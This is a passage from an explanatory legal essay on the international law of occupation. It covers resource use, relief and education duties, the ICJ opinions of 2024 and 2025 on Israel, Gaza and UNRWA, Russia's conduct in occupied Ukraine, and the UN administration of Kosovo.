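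The two governments could not agree on compensation, so the case returned to the Court. Congo claimed more than $11 billion. In February 2022 the judges awarded $325 million: $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for natural resources. They set each amount as a global sum because the evidence did not allow them to value the losses one by one. Uganda was to pay in five yearly instalments of $65 million, the last due in September 2026. The award shows that an occupant may have to pay for what it failed to protect. But it came more than sixteen years after the finding of liability, and poor records of illegal mining helped Uganda.

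In 2024 the International Court of Justice did find a government policy, so it applied the principle to Israel. It read Article 55 as covering natural resources generally, and held that an occupant may use them only sustainably and only as far as the occupation requires. Israel took military control of the West Bank's water in 1967 and transferred it to its national water company in 1982. Settlements had priority, while Palestinians needed military permits for wells and pipes and had to buy much of their water from Israel at a high price. Their supply was well below the level the World Health Organization recommends. Farmland shrank from about 2,400 square kilometres in 1980 to 1,000 in 2010.

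On minerals, the ICJ noted that Israeli quarries sent most of their output to Israel and that Israel had reportedly issued no quarrying permits to Palestinian companies in Area C since 1994. It found that Israel had broken its duties as usufructuary by diverting a large share of the resources to its own population. The settlers' needs could not justify this, just as they could not justify Israel's legislation. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2011 quarries ruling, which gave more weight to the small share of the deposit that Israel used than to the large share of the output that it received. The ICJ did not say whether an occupant may ever open a new mine.

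### Holding resources for a future government

In Iraq and East Timor, outside administrators had to decide what to do with oil and gas while neither country had a government of its own.

Security Council Resolution 1483 of May 2003 directed 95 per cent of Iraq's oil export revenue to a Development Fund for Iraq and the other 5 per cent to victims of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The occupying powers could sell the oil but had no right to profit from it. They decided how to spend the fund, in consultation with Iraqi officials, but only on purposes that benefited the Iraqi people, such as humanitarian needs, reconstruction and the civil administration. An International Advisory and Monitoring Board, with members from the UN, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and an Arab development fund, oversaw the auditors.

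The board did not meet until December 2003. It later criticised the lack of oil meters and the use of the fund for contracts without competitive bidding. In January 2005 the American inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction reported that the CPA had not properly controlled $8.8 billion that it had passed to Iraqi ministries. Bremer objected that the auditors expected peacetime accounting in the middle of a war. The CPA had spent or committed most of the money by the time control of the fund passed to the interim Iraqi government in June 2004.

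In 1989 Australia and Indonesia agreed by treaty to share petroleum equally in an area of the Timor Sea between Australia and East Timor, which Indonesia had taken by force. The UN mission could not endorse that treaty, but companies had already invested and East Timor needed the income. In February 2000 the mission and Australia exchanged notes that kept the treaty's terms in force until independence, without recognising Indonesia's annexation.

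The mission then negotiated better terms with a team that included Mari Alkatiri, later East Timor's first prime minister. Under the arrangement of July 2001, East Timor would receive 90 per cent of the petroleum revenue from the shared area and Australia 10 per cent. The UN did not bind the future state, and the text became a treaty only when East Timor's new government signed it on independence day, 20 May 2002. The government had little choice in practice, because it needed the money and because Australia had withdrawn from international courts' jurisdiction over maritime boundaries two months earlier. A boundary treaty in 2018 placed the largest field in the shared area, Bayu-Undan, wholly on East Timor's side, after companies had extracted much of its oil and gas.

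So East Timor's future government had a say before the money arrived, whereas Iraq's received a fund that others had largely spent. But Iraq had outside auditors from the start, at least on paper. Its occupants also could not wait for independence to restart the oil industry, because the state budget depended on it.

### Whether to leave the resources alone

If the law stops an occupant from developing resources, a poor population may lose jobs and income for as long as the occupation lasts. Gerhard von Glahn accepted in 1957 that normally only the sovereign may grant new concessions, but thought local conditions could make it desirable for an occupant to grant them in the inhabitants' interest. Dinstein adds that mines deteriorate if nobody maintains them. This is a good argument for keeping existing mines and wells working, but a weaker one for opening new ones. Oil left in the ground still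 belongs to the people, who can sell it later, although they lose by waiting if they are hungry now.

Lawyers have therefore proposed conditions for extracting resources. Clagett and Johnson would allow extraction that public order and the local economy require, for example where mining is the main source of work. The British manual forbids commitments that outlast the occupation. In 2002 the UN's chief lawyer, Hans Corell, advised the Security Council on Morocco's oil contracts in Western Sahara. He concluded that further exploration and extraction would be unlawful if they disregarded "the interests and wishes" of the territory's people. He cited the UN's consultations in East Timor as an example to follow.

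Corell's condition is stricter than a test of benefit alone. The EU's highest court later set a test of that kind for presuming the Sahrawi people's consent, and the EU's trade agreement with Morocco failed it. An occupant can hire local workers and pay royalties without asking anyone. If it must also obtain the agreement of the inhabitants' representatives, they can refuse, or insist that the money go into an account the occupant does not control.

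## Duties to feed, heal and educate

An occupant that leaves a country's property alone can still let its people go hungry. The Hague Regulations gave an occupant a general duty to restore civil life but no specific duty to supply food. In the winter of 1941–42, tens of thousands of Greeks starved under Axis occupation after the occupying armies seized food and a British blockade stopped imports. The Fourth Geneva Convention later added duties to provide food and medicine, maintain hospitals and help schools function.

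### How strict the duties are

Article 55 requires an occupant to ensure food and medical supplies "to the fullest extent of the means available to it", and to bring in what the territory lacks. The qualification excuses an occupant that cannot find or transport enough food, but not one that has the food and chooses not to send it.

Article 59 has no such qualification. If any part of the population lacks adequate supplies, the occupant must agree to relief from other states or impartial humanitarian organisations and help to deliver it. The difference makes sense because a poor occupant may be unable to feed a city but can almost always let others do so. Under Article 60, accepting relief does not release the occupant from its duty to supply the population.

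| Provision | What the occupant must do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | Facilitate the work of schools and children's institutions, and arrange care for war orphans if local institutions cannot | No exception for lack of means, but "facilitate" demands less than "ensure" |
| Article 55 | Ensure food and medical supplies | The occupant's available means |
| Article 56 | Maintain hospitals and public health together with local authorities, and let medical staff work | The occupant's available means |
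| Article 59 | Accept outside relief and help to deliver it | Applies only when supplies are inadequate |
| Article 61 | Let a neutral body supervise distribution, and exempt relief from taxes | Taxes that the territory's own economy needs |
| Article 62 | Let individuals receive relief parcels | Imperative reasons of security |
| Protocol I, Article 69 | Ensure clothing, bedding, shelter, other supplies essential to survival and objects for worship | The occupant's available means |

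Israel has not joined Protocol I, but in 2025 the International Court of Justice held that the list of supplies in Article 69 reflects customary international law, so it binds Israel.

### The blockade of Gaza

UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, has worked in Gaza and the West Bank since 1950. Before October 2023 it taught about 300,000 children and treated about 900,000 patients in Gaza. In January 2024 Israel alleged that UNRWA employees had taken part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In October 2024 Israel's parliament passed two laws that barred Israeli officials from any contact with the agency and banned it from operating in what Israel considers its own territory, including East Jerusalem.

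The UN General Assembly responded in December by asking the International Court of Justice what obligations Israel had, as an occupying power and a UN member, toward the UN, other international organisations and third states working in the occupied territory. The question expressly covered the delivery of supplies essential to the population's survival. The Assembly wanted an answer "with the utmost urgency", according to the Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 October 2025* (2025). The judges took ten months, during which a complete blockade of aid began and ended.

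The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) describes Israel's blockade of aid to Gaza. A ceasefire in January 2025 had let in more aid for 42 days. On 2 March Israel stopped all of it, giving as one reason that Hamas stole supplies to finance its operations. No aid entered until 19 May, 78 days later. By 12 May the IPC, a body of 21 organisations that classifies food crises, reported that half a million people, about one in five, faced starvation.

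On 27 May Israel started a new distribution system through a private body, the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, with a few sites mainly in the south. The UN and other aid organisations refused to take part because they thought the system endangered people and did not meet their needs. By early September, UN officials had counted more than 2,100 Palestinians killed while seeking aid near the foundation's sites or along the routes of food convoys. Israel blamed Hamas for disrupting the distribution and said its soldiers could fire near aid sites only in response to a clear and immediate threat to life. It also said the aid entering Gaza far exceeded civilians' immediate needs. On 22 August the IPC concluded that part of Gaza was in famine, which Israel disputed, calling the finding methodologically flawed.

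### Security and the duty to accept relief

The General Assembly had asked what Israel's obligations were, so the judges did not decide whether Israel had broken them, although they wrote that its conduct raised "serious concerns". They found that Gaza's population lacked adequate supplies and that Article 59 therefore applied. An occupant must not only let lorries through but also use all the means it has to see that people receive aid regularly and fairly, and its forces may not threaten or attack those who come to collect it. Article 59 mentions food, medicine and clothing, and the judges also counted water, shelter, fuel for cooking and for incubators, and wheelchairs as relief.

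Israel relied heavily on security arguments. The judges answered that security is not a "free-standing exception" to humanitarian law, so an occupant must point to a specific rule that lets it limit a duty. Under such rules, an occupant may search relief consignments. Article 60 also lets it divert them in cases of urgent necessity, but only in the population's interest and with the consent of the Protecting Power, a neutral state that looks after the other side's interests. Article 63 lets it impose temporary and exceptional restrictions on relief societies for urgent reasons of security. An occupant may therefore inspect or delay a convoy, but it may never suspend all humanitarian work for security reasons.

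This reasoning is persuasive. The states that drafted the Convention made security exceptions in particular articles and attached conditions to them, and those conditions would be pointless if a general exception also existed. The Court's allowance for intense fighting may tempt an occupant to claim that something it chose not to do was impossible in practice, but the judges required occupants to invoke security in good faith.

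All eleven judges agreed that Israel must ensure essential supplies, protect relief and medical staff, let the ICRC visit detainees, and respect the bans on forcible transfer and on starvation as a method of warfare. By ten votes to one, they found that Israel must accept relief, including from UNRWA, meet its human rights duties, and cooperate with the UN. Three findings about the immunities of the UN and its staff passed by the same vote.

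### Whether Israel could refuse UNRWA

Article 59 refers to impartial humanitarian organisations in general, so an occupant may in principle choose among them. But the judges held that its choice must leave the population adequately supplied. They concluded that nobody could replace UNRWA, which ran much of Gaza's basic infrastructure, at short notice without a proper transition plan. Israel had no replacement during the blockade.

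Israel argued that UNRWA was not impartial. The judges distinguished impartiality, which means giving aid according to need, from neutrality, which means not taking sides. Article 59 requires only impartiality, but neutrality can also matter because an organisation that takes sides may be unable to give aid fairly. The judges found no evidence that UNRWA had discriminated in distributing aid. Israel claimed that at least 1,462 of UNRWA's employees in Gaza, nearly 12 per cent, belonged to Hamas or other armed groups, but the judges found this claim unsubstantiated. UN investigators had examined 19 employees, and the UN dismissed nine who might have taken part in the attack of 7 October 2023. A review led by the former French foreign minister Catherine Colonna found that UNRWA had more developed neutrality procedures than comparable organisations, but recommended 50 improvements.

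Vice-President Julia Sebutinde cast the only dissenting votes. In *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Sebutinde* (2025), she agreed that Israel must ensure supplies but thought it could decide how to deliver them and refuse to work with an organisation it had good reason to distrust. She pointed out that Colonna's task was to assess UNRWA's procedures, not to decide whether Israel's specific allegations were true. This is a fair criticism of relying too heavily on the review, though Israel still had to provide evidence for its allegations.

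Sebutinde and the majority start from nearly the same rule on choosing who delivers aid, and disagree mainly about the facts. She wrote that Israel had consistently provided aid through other channels during the war, which is hard to reconcile with 78 days in which none entered. She also cited Mali, Burundi and Ethiopia, which had expelled UN missions or officials. Those governments were acting in their own countries, though, and she accepted that an occupant is not sovereign. But she had reason to complain that the majority was vague about an occupant's authority over UN agencies. The majority held that Israel may not decide on their presence "in the same way as in its own territory", without explaining what it may decide.

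### Israel's response

Israel's foreign ministry rejected the opinion as political the day the judges delivered it. A new ceasefire had begun on 10 October, and more food was entering Gaza. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation closed in November 2025. In December the IPC found that no part of the territory was still in famine, although about 1.6 million people still faced severe food shortages.

Israel did not change its policy on UNRWA. On 8 December 2025, Israeli officials and police entered the agency's East Jerusalem compound and raised the Israeli flag, and in January 2026 Israeli bulldozers demolished buildings there. At the end of December 2025, Israel announced that it would withdraw the licences of 37 international aid organisations, including Médecins Sans Frontières, for not meeting new registration rules. The UN General Assembly had meanwhile extended UNRWA's mandate to June 2029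 and voted 139 to 12 to demand that Israel comply with the opinion.

### Schools and children

Article 50 requires an occupant to work with national and local authorities to keep existing children's institutions running. The occupant may not change a child's personal status, which includes nationality, or enlist children in organisations subordinate to it. If war orphans have no relative or friend to look after them, people of their own nationality, language and religion should care for and teach them where possible.

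The article does not specify what schools should teach. After 1967 Israel tried to replace the Jordanian curriculum in the West Bank, but teachers went on strike, and Israel accepted Jordanian textbooks with some passages removed. In 2003 the occupying powers in Iraq had Ba'athist propaganda cut from school textbooks. An occupant can defend such cuts as necessary for public order if they are limited, but replacing an entire curriculum with its own is much harder to justify on that ground.

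Russia has done this in occupied Ukraine. In January 2024 the ICJ found, by thirteen votes to two, that Russia had violated the convention against racial discrimination in the way it ran Ukrainian-language schooling in Crimea. The number of pupils taught in Ukrainian there had fallen by 80 per cent in the first year after Russia took control in 2014, and by a further half in the next. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2024 that in areas occupied since 2022, Russian authorities had imposed their curriculum, detained teachers who refused to cooperate, and threatened parents whose children studied in Ukrainian schools online. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for indoctrinating Ukrainian pupils and for transferring children to Russia, where many were adopted by Russian families.

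Russia says it moved children out of danger. Article 49 of the Convention allows an occupant to evacuate people for their safety, but requires the occupant to return them once the fighting in the area ends. In 2022 Russia made it easier for Ukrainian orphans to become Russian citizens, which Article 50 forbids and which does not fit a temporary evacuation. In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for President Vladimir Putin and his children's rights commissioner, Maria Lvova-Belova, on suspicion of unlawfully deporting and transferring children.

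The courts based their findings on schools mainly on human rights treaties, so what Article 50 itself requires of a curriculum is less settled. The ICRC's 2025 Commentary covers the article, and The Public's *Protection of children under occupation* reports that Ukraine's human rights commissioner, Dmytro Lubinets, welcomed the Commentary's guidance on deportation, digital risks and attempts to change children's identities. Lubinets speaks for one side in the war, but Article 50 bans changing a child's status, which supports the concern about identity.

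### Who pays for the occupation

UN agencies and foreign donors have paid for much of what the Convention requires of Israel. The judges acknowledged in 2025 that this work had been central to Israel's performance of its duties under Articles 55 and 56. Critics object that such aid lets an occupant keep control while others pay. In her 2005 article "Killing with Kindness", the political scientist Anne Le More argued that donors were in effect financing Israel's occupation because they were unwilling to confront its policies.

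The Convention partly resolves this objection. The Court held that an occupant must either support the agencies' work or otherwise ensure that people receive what they need. If Israel reduces the agencies' capacity, its own duties grow, so a ban on UNRWA's schools would require Israel to do more for education itself. But neither the Convention nor the opinion requires an occupant to reimburse donors. As long as donors pay and the aid gets through, an occupant can fulfil much of its duty at their expense.

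If donors stopped paying, the inhabitants would suffer first, and the blockade showed that an occupant might not fill the gap. It would be fairer to bill the occupant afterwards, though no treaty provides for this. Aid agencies keep accounts, so their claims would be easier to prove than Congo's claims for looted minerals.

### Whether welfare prolongs control

Another objection is that welfare duties help an occupant stay. It can cite them as a reason to remain or to make more laws, and people who depend on it for food or medical treatment will find it harder to resist. In 2024 the ICJ found that Palestinians' dependence on Israel for basic goods and services impaired their right to self-determination. In occupied Ukraine, Physicians for Human Rights documented cases in which people without Russian passports could not get medical care. The Convention does not let an occupant impose this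 condition, because the duties cover the whole population.

These duties also make an occupation more expensive, which gives the occupant a reason to leave. They can make inhabitants dependent on the occupant, but that risk varies with the service. Articles 50 and 56 direct the occupant to work with local authorities, so schools and hospitals can continue after it leaves. Article 55 has no equivalent safeguard for food, and an occupant that controls the crossings can feed people while preventing them from trading or farming.

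Sebutinde argued that an occupant must not obstruct self-determination but has no duty to promote it. Even on that view, feeding people would not justify keeping them dependent, because restrictions that stop them from supporting themselves obstruct self-determination. The 2025 opinion did not set out how an occupant should help a population become self-sufficient, since the General Assembly had asked mainly about access for aid.

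## How long control may last

On a literal reading of the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupant's own duties to supply food, maintain hospitals and support schools expire one year after the fighting ends, even if its army stays for decades. The law of occupation treats foreign rule as temporary but sets no date by which the occupant must leave. Lawyers have drawn very different conclusions from this about Israel's occupation of the Palestinian territory, which began in June 1967.

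### A temporary state without a deadline

Many of an occupant's duties make sense only if it will eventually leave. It must respect the existing laws because a later government will have to work with them, and it must preserve the capital of public land because the land belongs to someone else. Article 54 of the Convention also forbids it from altering the status of judges and public officials.

Neither the Hague Regulations nor the Convention sets a time limit. Yusuf (2024) explains in *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf* that the rules grew out of European practice, in which occupied land usually went back to its sovereign within about a year after the fighting. A deadline would also have been hard to write. If the rules themselves expired, the inhabitants would lose their protection while foreign soldiers were still there. If the occupant's permission to stay expired, a state that had repelled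 an invader might have to withdraw while the invader was still dangerous. But without a deadline, an occupant that does not want peace on the available terms can stay.

Article 6 of the Convention comes closest to a time limit. One year after the "general close of military operations", most of the Convention ceases to apply in occupied territory. An occupant that still exercises the functions of government remains bound by 43 listed articles, including those that bar protected people from renouncing their rights, bar the occupant from moving its own civilians into the territory, and require it to accept outside relief. Articles 50, 55 and 56, on schools, food and hospitals, are not on the list.

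In 2004 the International Court of Justice applied this literally and held that only the listed articles still protected people in the West Bank. In 2024 the Court took the opposite view after looking at the records of the 1949 conference. The drafters had expected local authorities to be largely running the country again within a year. The Court held that where that has not happened, all of the occupant's obligations under the Convention continue.

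This reading fits the text poorly, because Article 6 provides for an occupant still governing after a year and gives it the shorter list of duties. Under the literal reading, though, an occupant would benefit from staying, because it would have fewer duties in its second year than in its first. Protocol I of 1977 removed the one-year rule for the states that have joined it, but Israel has not joined.

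### Whether time changes an occupant's powers

Israel's Supreme Court developed the argument that a long occupation widens an occupant's powers. In 1972 it considered a strike at a Bethlehem hospital run by a Christian society. Jordanian labour law provided for arbitration, but the machinery for it did not exist, so the military commander amended the law to set that machinery up. The majority upheld the amendment, reasoning that a society's needs change during a long occupation and that an occupant responsible for civil life must respond to them. Justice Haim Cohn dissented, reading Article 43 of the Hague Regulations more narrowly. The court later relied on the length of the occupation to uphold the value added tax in 1983 and the Israeli quarries in 2011.

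The argument is attractive because a law that an occupant may never update will eventually harm the people it governs. In the hospital case, nobody in Bethlehem would have gained from a labour law that could not settle strikes. But it is also dangerous, because in the quarries case the same reasoning helped Israeli companies to sell West Bank stone in Israel.

Other lawyers hold that time should narrow an occupant's powers. Military necessity is a weaker excuse in the thirtieth year than in the first month, because the occupant has had time to find other ways to protect itself. The inhabitants also lose more, because a two-year occupation postpones an election, while after fifty years most of them have never lived under a government of their own. The Israeli court itself used time as a limit in the Elon Moreh case of 1979, when it held that a military government could not establish a settlement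 intended to outlast it.

In 2024 the International Court of Justice rejected the wider reading and did not adopt the narrower one. It said that the passage of time does not release an occupant from its duties or expand the "limited and enumerated powers" it has under humanitarian law. An occupant can still respond to new needs, because Article 64 of the Convention already lets it make laws essential for orderly government, and what is essential may be different after forty years. On this view, the amendment in the hospital case could be lawful if it was essential in 1972, but the length of the occupation would not in itself justify it.

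### Breaking the rules and having no right to stay

An occupier that breaks the law in how it governs must repair the damage but may still have the right to stay. Once that right ends, it must leave, however well it has governed. For decades most governments treated Israel as an occupier that still had the right to stay. The United Nations' *State of Palestine Hails ‘Meaningful’, Rapid Progress on Political Reconciliation* (2017) reports a speech in which Michael Lynk, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territory, said that the international community regarded Israel as a lawful occupant that took illegal actions.

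An occupant whose conduct is unlawful must change that conduct but may keep its army in place, while an occupant whose presence is unlawful must withdraw, even if it starts to treat the inhabitants well. It is harder to say whether bad enough conduct can end the right to be there, as some breaches end a lease.

In their 2005 article "Illegal Occupation", the Israeli scholars Orna Ben-Naftali, Aeyal Gross and Keren Michaeli argued that an occupation can itself become illegal. They identified three basic principles behind the law of occupation: the occupant does not acquire sovereignty, it manages the territory in trust for the inhabitants, and its rule is temporary. Breaking a particular rule, such as the ban on collective punishment, does not make an occupation illegal, but violating the basic principles does, because the occupant is then no longer doing what the law permits occupants to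 do. They also argued that Israel benefited from ambiguity, because it used an occupant's powers in the territory while treating parts of it as its own.

The main precedent for unlawful presence is Namibia, where South Africa stayed after the General Assembly terminated its mandate in 1966. South Africa had extended its system of racial segregation to the territory and refused to accept UN supervision. The Security Council declared its continued presence illegal in 1970 and asked the International Court of Justice about the consequences. In June 1971 the judges advised, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa must withdraw immediately. They reasoned that a party's deliberate and persistent violation of an agreement lets the other side end it, and that this rule applied to the mandate.

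South Africa had claimed a right to govern Namibia even without the mandate, based on its original conquest, its long occupation, and its claim that the inhabitants benefited from its rule and wanted it. The Court rejected all of these. South Africa also offered to hold a plebiscite, but the judges declined to consider it because they had already found South Africa's presence illegal. Other states had to avoid any dealings that implied South Africa's rule was lawful, but they could still recognise the births, marriages and deaths it registered, because refusing to do so would have hurt the Namibians. South Africa did not leave until Namibia became independent in 1990.

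Lynk (2017), in *Situation of human rights in the Palestinian territories occupied since 1967*, applied the lessons of Namibia to occupation. As he explains in *Prolonged Occupation or Illegal Occupant?*, the treaties do not say whether an occupant can become illegal, so he derived his test from general principles of law. An occupant is lawful only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not annex any of the territory.
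- Its occupation is temporary, so it must work to create the conditions for leaving, such as public order and a functioning economy.
- It acts in the best interests of the inhabitants.
- It administers the territory in good faith, which he explained as acting honestly, loyally, reasonably and diligently.

Lynk concluded that Israel had failed all four parts of the test. In his statement presenting it, he added that an occupant needs a greater justification the longer it stays. This addresses the lack of a deadline without setting one, since the occupant must explain every extra year.

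The analogy with Namibia has a weakness. The UN could revoke South Africa's mandate, which came from the League, but an occupant has no mandate to revoke. The Security Council has also never declared Israel's presence as a whole illegal. Benvenisti has made a related proposal, that an occupation becomes illegal if the occupant refuses to work seriously for peace. According to a legal analysis in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, too few states have accepted such a rule for it to be customary law. That objection also applies to Lynk's third and fourth conditions, but much less to the first, because almost all states have accepted the ban on annexation.

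### The question put to the Court in 2022

On 30 December 2022, the General Assembly voted 87 to 26 to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. It asked first about the legal consequences of Israel's violation of Palestinian self-determination, its prolonged occupation, settlement and annexation, and its discriminatory laws. It then asked how these policies affected "the legal status of the occupation" and what legal consequences that status had for other states and the UN.

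The Assembly had assumed in its question that Israel had broken the law, but the judges decided to examine that for themselves. They left out Israel's conduct in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, because the Assembly could not have had that conduct in mind when it asked.

The International Court of Justice first considered the length of Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, which by 2024 had lasted 57 years. In its view, an occupation's length does not by itself change its status under humanitarian law. But the occupant must comply at all times with the rules on the use of force and with the right of self-determination, so a presence that was lawful at the start may become unlawful.

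### From annexation to unlawful presence

The Court treated conduct showing an intention to control occupied territory permanently as a sign of annexation, even without a formal declaration. Israel had formally annexed East Jerusalem, but in Area C of the West Bank the judges inferred the intention from settlements and infrastructure that Israel had designed to be permanent. In a separate declaration, the Court's president, Nawaf Salam, cited a UN figure of just under 700,000 settlers, up from 520,000 in 2012. He also recalled that the Israeli foreign ministry's legal adviser, Theodor Meron, had warned in September 1967 that civilian settlements would violate the Convention.

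The judges also found that Israel's laws and measures kept settlers and Palestinians almost completely separate. This breached Article 3 of the convention against racial discrimination, which prohibits racial segregation and apartheid. The Court did not specify which of the two it had found, but Salam wrote that the elements of apartheid were present.

The Court found that Israel had harmed the Palestinians' right to self-determination in four ways. Settlements and annexation had broken up the territory in which they were entitled to form a state. Israel's policies had caused Palestinians to leave parts of it and divided those who stayed. Israel had also used natural resources that belonged to them and obstructed their economic, social and cultural development. The Court held that under foreign occupation the right to self-determination is a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not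 depart even by agreement.

An occupation is a continuing use of force in foreign territory, so the law on the use of force applies for as long as the occupation lasts. That law never allows a state to acquire territory by force. The Court concluded that Israel had abused its position as occupant by annexing land and frustrating self-determination, and that this "sustained abuse" made its presence unlawful in all the territory it had occupied in 1967.

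| Finding | Votes | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's continued presence is unlawful | 11–4 | Sebutinde, Tomka, Abraham, Aurescu |
| Israel must end it as rapidly as possible | 11–4 | Sebutinde, Tomka, Abraham, Aurescu |
| Israel must stop new settlement activity at once and evacuate all settlers | 14–1 | Sebutinde |
| Israel must make reparation | 14–1 | Sebutinde |
| Other states must not recognise the situation as legal or help to maintain it | 12–3 | Sebutinde, Abraham, Aurescu |
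| The UN and other international organisations must not recognise it as legal | 12–3 | Sebutinde, Abraham, Aurescu |
| The UN should consider how to end the presence | 12–3 | Sebutinde, Abraham, Aurescu |

Reparation includes returning land and other property seized since 1967 and allowing displaced Palestinians to go home. Other states must distinguish between Israel and the occupied territory in their dealings. They must not make treaties with Israel when it claims to act for the territory, or enter into trade that may entrench Israel's presence there. They must also take steps to prevent trade and investment that help to maintain the situation.

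### Whether the conclusion follows

*Joint opinion of Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu* (2024) accepted most of the Court's criticism of Israel, agreeing that the settlements were illegal and that Israel was gradually incorporating most of Area C. But the judges thought the Court had not shown why this unlawful conduct made Israel's presence unlawful. If annexation is the wrong, they reasoned, the remedy is to end the annexation and cancel its effects, after which Israel would still be an occupant with an occupant's duties. They added that every occupation prevents self-determination while it lasts, so preventing it cannot be enough to make an occupation illegal.

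The Court treats occupation as a continuing use of force, which partly explains how an occupant's violations can make its presence unlawful. A state that keeps its army in foreign land to acquire it is using force for a forbidden purpose, so the army's presence is part of the violation. Judge Tladi writes in *Declaration of Judge Tladi* that not every violation makes an occupant's presence unlawful, but that Israel's were so serious that nobody could still claim its purpose was that of an ordinary occupant.

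This reasoning fits East Jerusalem and Area C best. The three judges pointed out that Israel had removed its settlements from Gaza in 2005 and that the Court cited no evidence of a plan to annex it. The majority replied that the whole territory is one unit in which the Palestinians have a right to self-determination. That explains why Israel must respect Gaza's connection with the West Bank, but it does not show that whatever control Israel kept over Gaza served to acquire land.

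A state may also have two purposes at once. Israel could want to annex Area C and also need soldiers on the Jordanian border for its defence. To decide whether defence could justify some presence, the Court would have had to apply the tests for self-defence, which require force to be necessary and proportionate. Yusuf did apply them. In his view, an occupant cannot rely on a threat that may arise in future, and half a century of occupation exceeds any specific defensive need. He therefore concluded that the occupation's excessive length was a separate reason it was unlawful.

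Longobardo agrees with the Court's conclusion but criticises how it avoided ruling on the war of 1967. If Israel attacked in lawful self-defence, its presence was lawful at first and became unlawful later, but the judges did not say when. If the attack was unlawful, the presence was unlawful from the start. The Court ordered restitution for seizures going back to 1967, which fits the second possibility better. The three dissenting judges thought the Court lacked the evidence to rule on the war. The missing date matters more for reparation than for Israel's duty to leave, though seizures that violated the law of occupation were wrongful whether or not the presence was lawful.

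The two approaches would differ on an army that stayed for forty years, without settling or annexing anything, because its enemy refused to make peace. On Yusuf's reasoning, the army would have to show a continuing and immediate threat. The majority's reasoning leaves the case open, because it rests on annexation and on the use of occupation to leave a people in indefinite uncertainty. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has suggested, in a case about Western Sahara, that all occupation is incompatible with self-determination. Judge Iwasawa rejected this view in his separate opinion.

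### Security and the terms of withdrawal

Vice-President Sebutinde's dissenting opinion (2024) goes further than the three judges' opinion. She argued that Israel took the territory in lawful self-defence, that no rule makes a lawful occupation unlawful because of how long it lasts, and that Israel had its own claims to sovereignty there. She noted that the Court had not called the occupation illegal in its 2004 opinion. Longobardo answers that the General Assembly had not asked the Court to decide that.

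Her practical argument is more persuasive. Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967 linked Israel's withdrawal to every state's right to live within secure borders. Israel left Gaza in 2005 without security guarantees, and Hamas later took control of the territory and attacked Israel from there. She feared that the same could happen in the West Bank. The three judges also thought that serious threats could justify Israel keeping some control until it had sufficient guarantees, but they accepted that it must leave as soon as its security no longer requires it to stay.

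The Court held that security concerns cannot override the ban on acquiring territory by force, and that the Oslo Accords do not permit a permanent Israeli presence for security purposes. Both points are sound, but they do not address the argument for a temporary military presence. Salam gave a fuller answer, writing that if withdrawal required Israel to agree that its security claims had been met, the state responsible for the violation could veto an end to it. Negotiations should therefore concern how Israel withdraws rather than whether it does.

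The Court's wording leaves some room for this. The Court told South Africa to leave Namibia "immediately", but it told Israel to leave "as rapidly as possible" and left the details to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Sebutinde thought the wording on Israel had the same effect as a demand for immediate withdrawal, which seems too harsh a reading. She also relied on the danger to settlers left behind. That argument is circular, because Israel had moved them there in breach of the Convention. The other fourteen judges, including the three who shared her concern about security, voted for the settlers' evacuation. The disagreement is therefore about soldiers, and who decides when the threat is low enough for them to leave.

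### The General Assembly's deadline

In September 2024 the General Assembly set a deadline, which the treaties had not done. By 124 votes to 14, with 43 abstentions, it demanded that Israel end its unlawful presence within twelve months. The resolution did not bind Israel, which had rejected the advisory opinion. Only the Security Council could have enforced the deadline, and the United States, Israel's closest ally, has a veto there.

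Israel still controlled the West Bank and East Jerusalem when the twelve months ended in September 2025. A month earlier, Israeli planners had approved about 3,400 homes in E1, east of Jerusalem. The homes would help to separate the northern West Bank from the south. In December 2025 Israel's security cabinet approved 19 more settlements. Some governments acted on the Court's findings about trade. Slovenia banned imports from the settlements in August 2025, and Spain did so the following month.

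The Security Council's approach to Gaza was closer to that of the dissenting judges. Resolution 2803 of November 2025 linked Israel's withdrawal to progress in disarming Hamas and other armed groups, and allowed Israeli forces to keep a security perimeter until Gaza no longer posed a threat. The Council also said that conditions for a path to Palestinian statehood "may finally be in place" after reforms by the Palestinian Authority and progress in rebuilding Gaza. The Court had held that an occupant may not attach conditions to a people's right to self-determination. The Security Council set these conditions, but Israel helps to set the standards for its own withdrawal.

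Israel still governed East Jerusalem and Area C in 2026, after the Assembly's deadline had passed, so it still had an occupant's duties there.

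## Full governing powers in Kosovo and their use against elected bodies

The UN official who governed Kosovo from 1999 claimed nearly all the powers of a state, whereas an occupant has only the powers that the law of occupation gives it. On 25 July 1999 Bernard Kouchner, whom the Secretary-General had appointed as Special Representative, signed *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999) of the United Nations Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK). In it, UNMIK took "all legislative and executive authority" in the territory, including the administration of the courts. The Special Representative exercised this authority, and could appoint and remove anyone in the civil administration or the judiciary.

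Kouchner backdated the regulation to 10 June, the day the Security Council created the mission. In October, UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/14* (1999) also let him appoint and replace an administrator for each of Kosovo's five regions. He could therefore write laws, choose the officials who applied them and dismiss the judges who interpreted them.

### What the Security Council had authorised

The UN Security Council's *S/RES/1244* (1999), which passed by 14 votes with China abstaining, authorised the Secretary-General to set up an "international civil presence" to give Kosovo an interim administration. The mission's tasks included basic civilian administration "where and as long as required", policing, reconstruction, protecting human rights and organising elections. Lawmaking is not among the tasks listed. Kouchner reasonably inferred a power to make laws, since Yugoslav officials were leaving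 and nobody else could make rules, but he decided the extent of that power himself.

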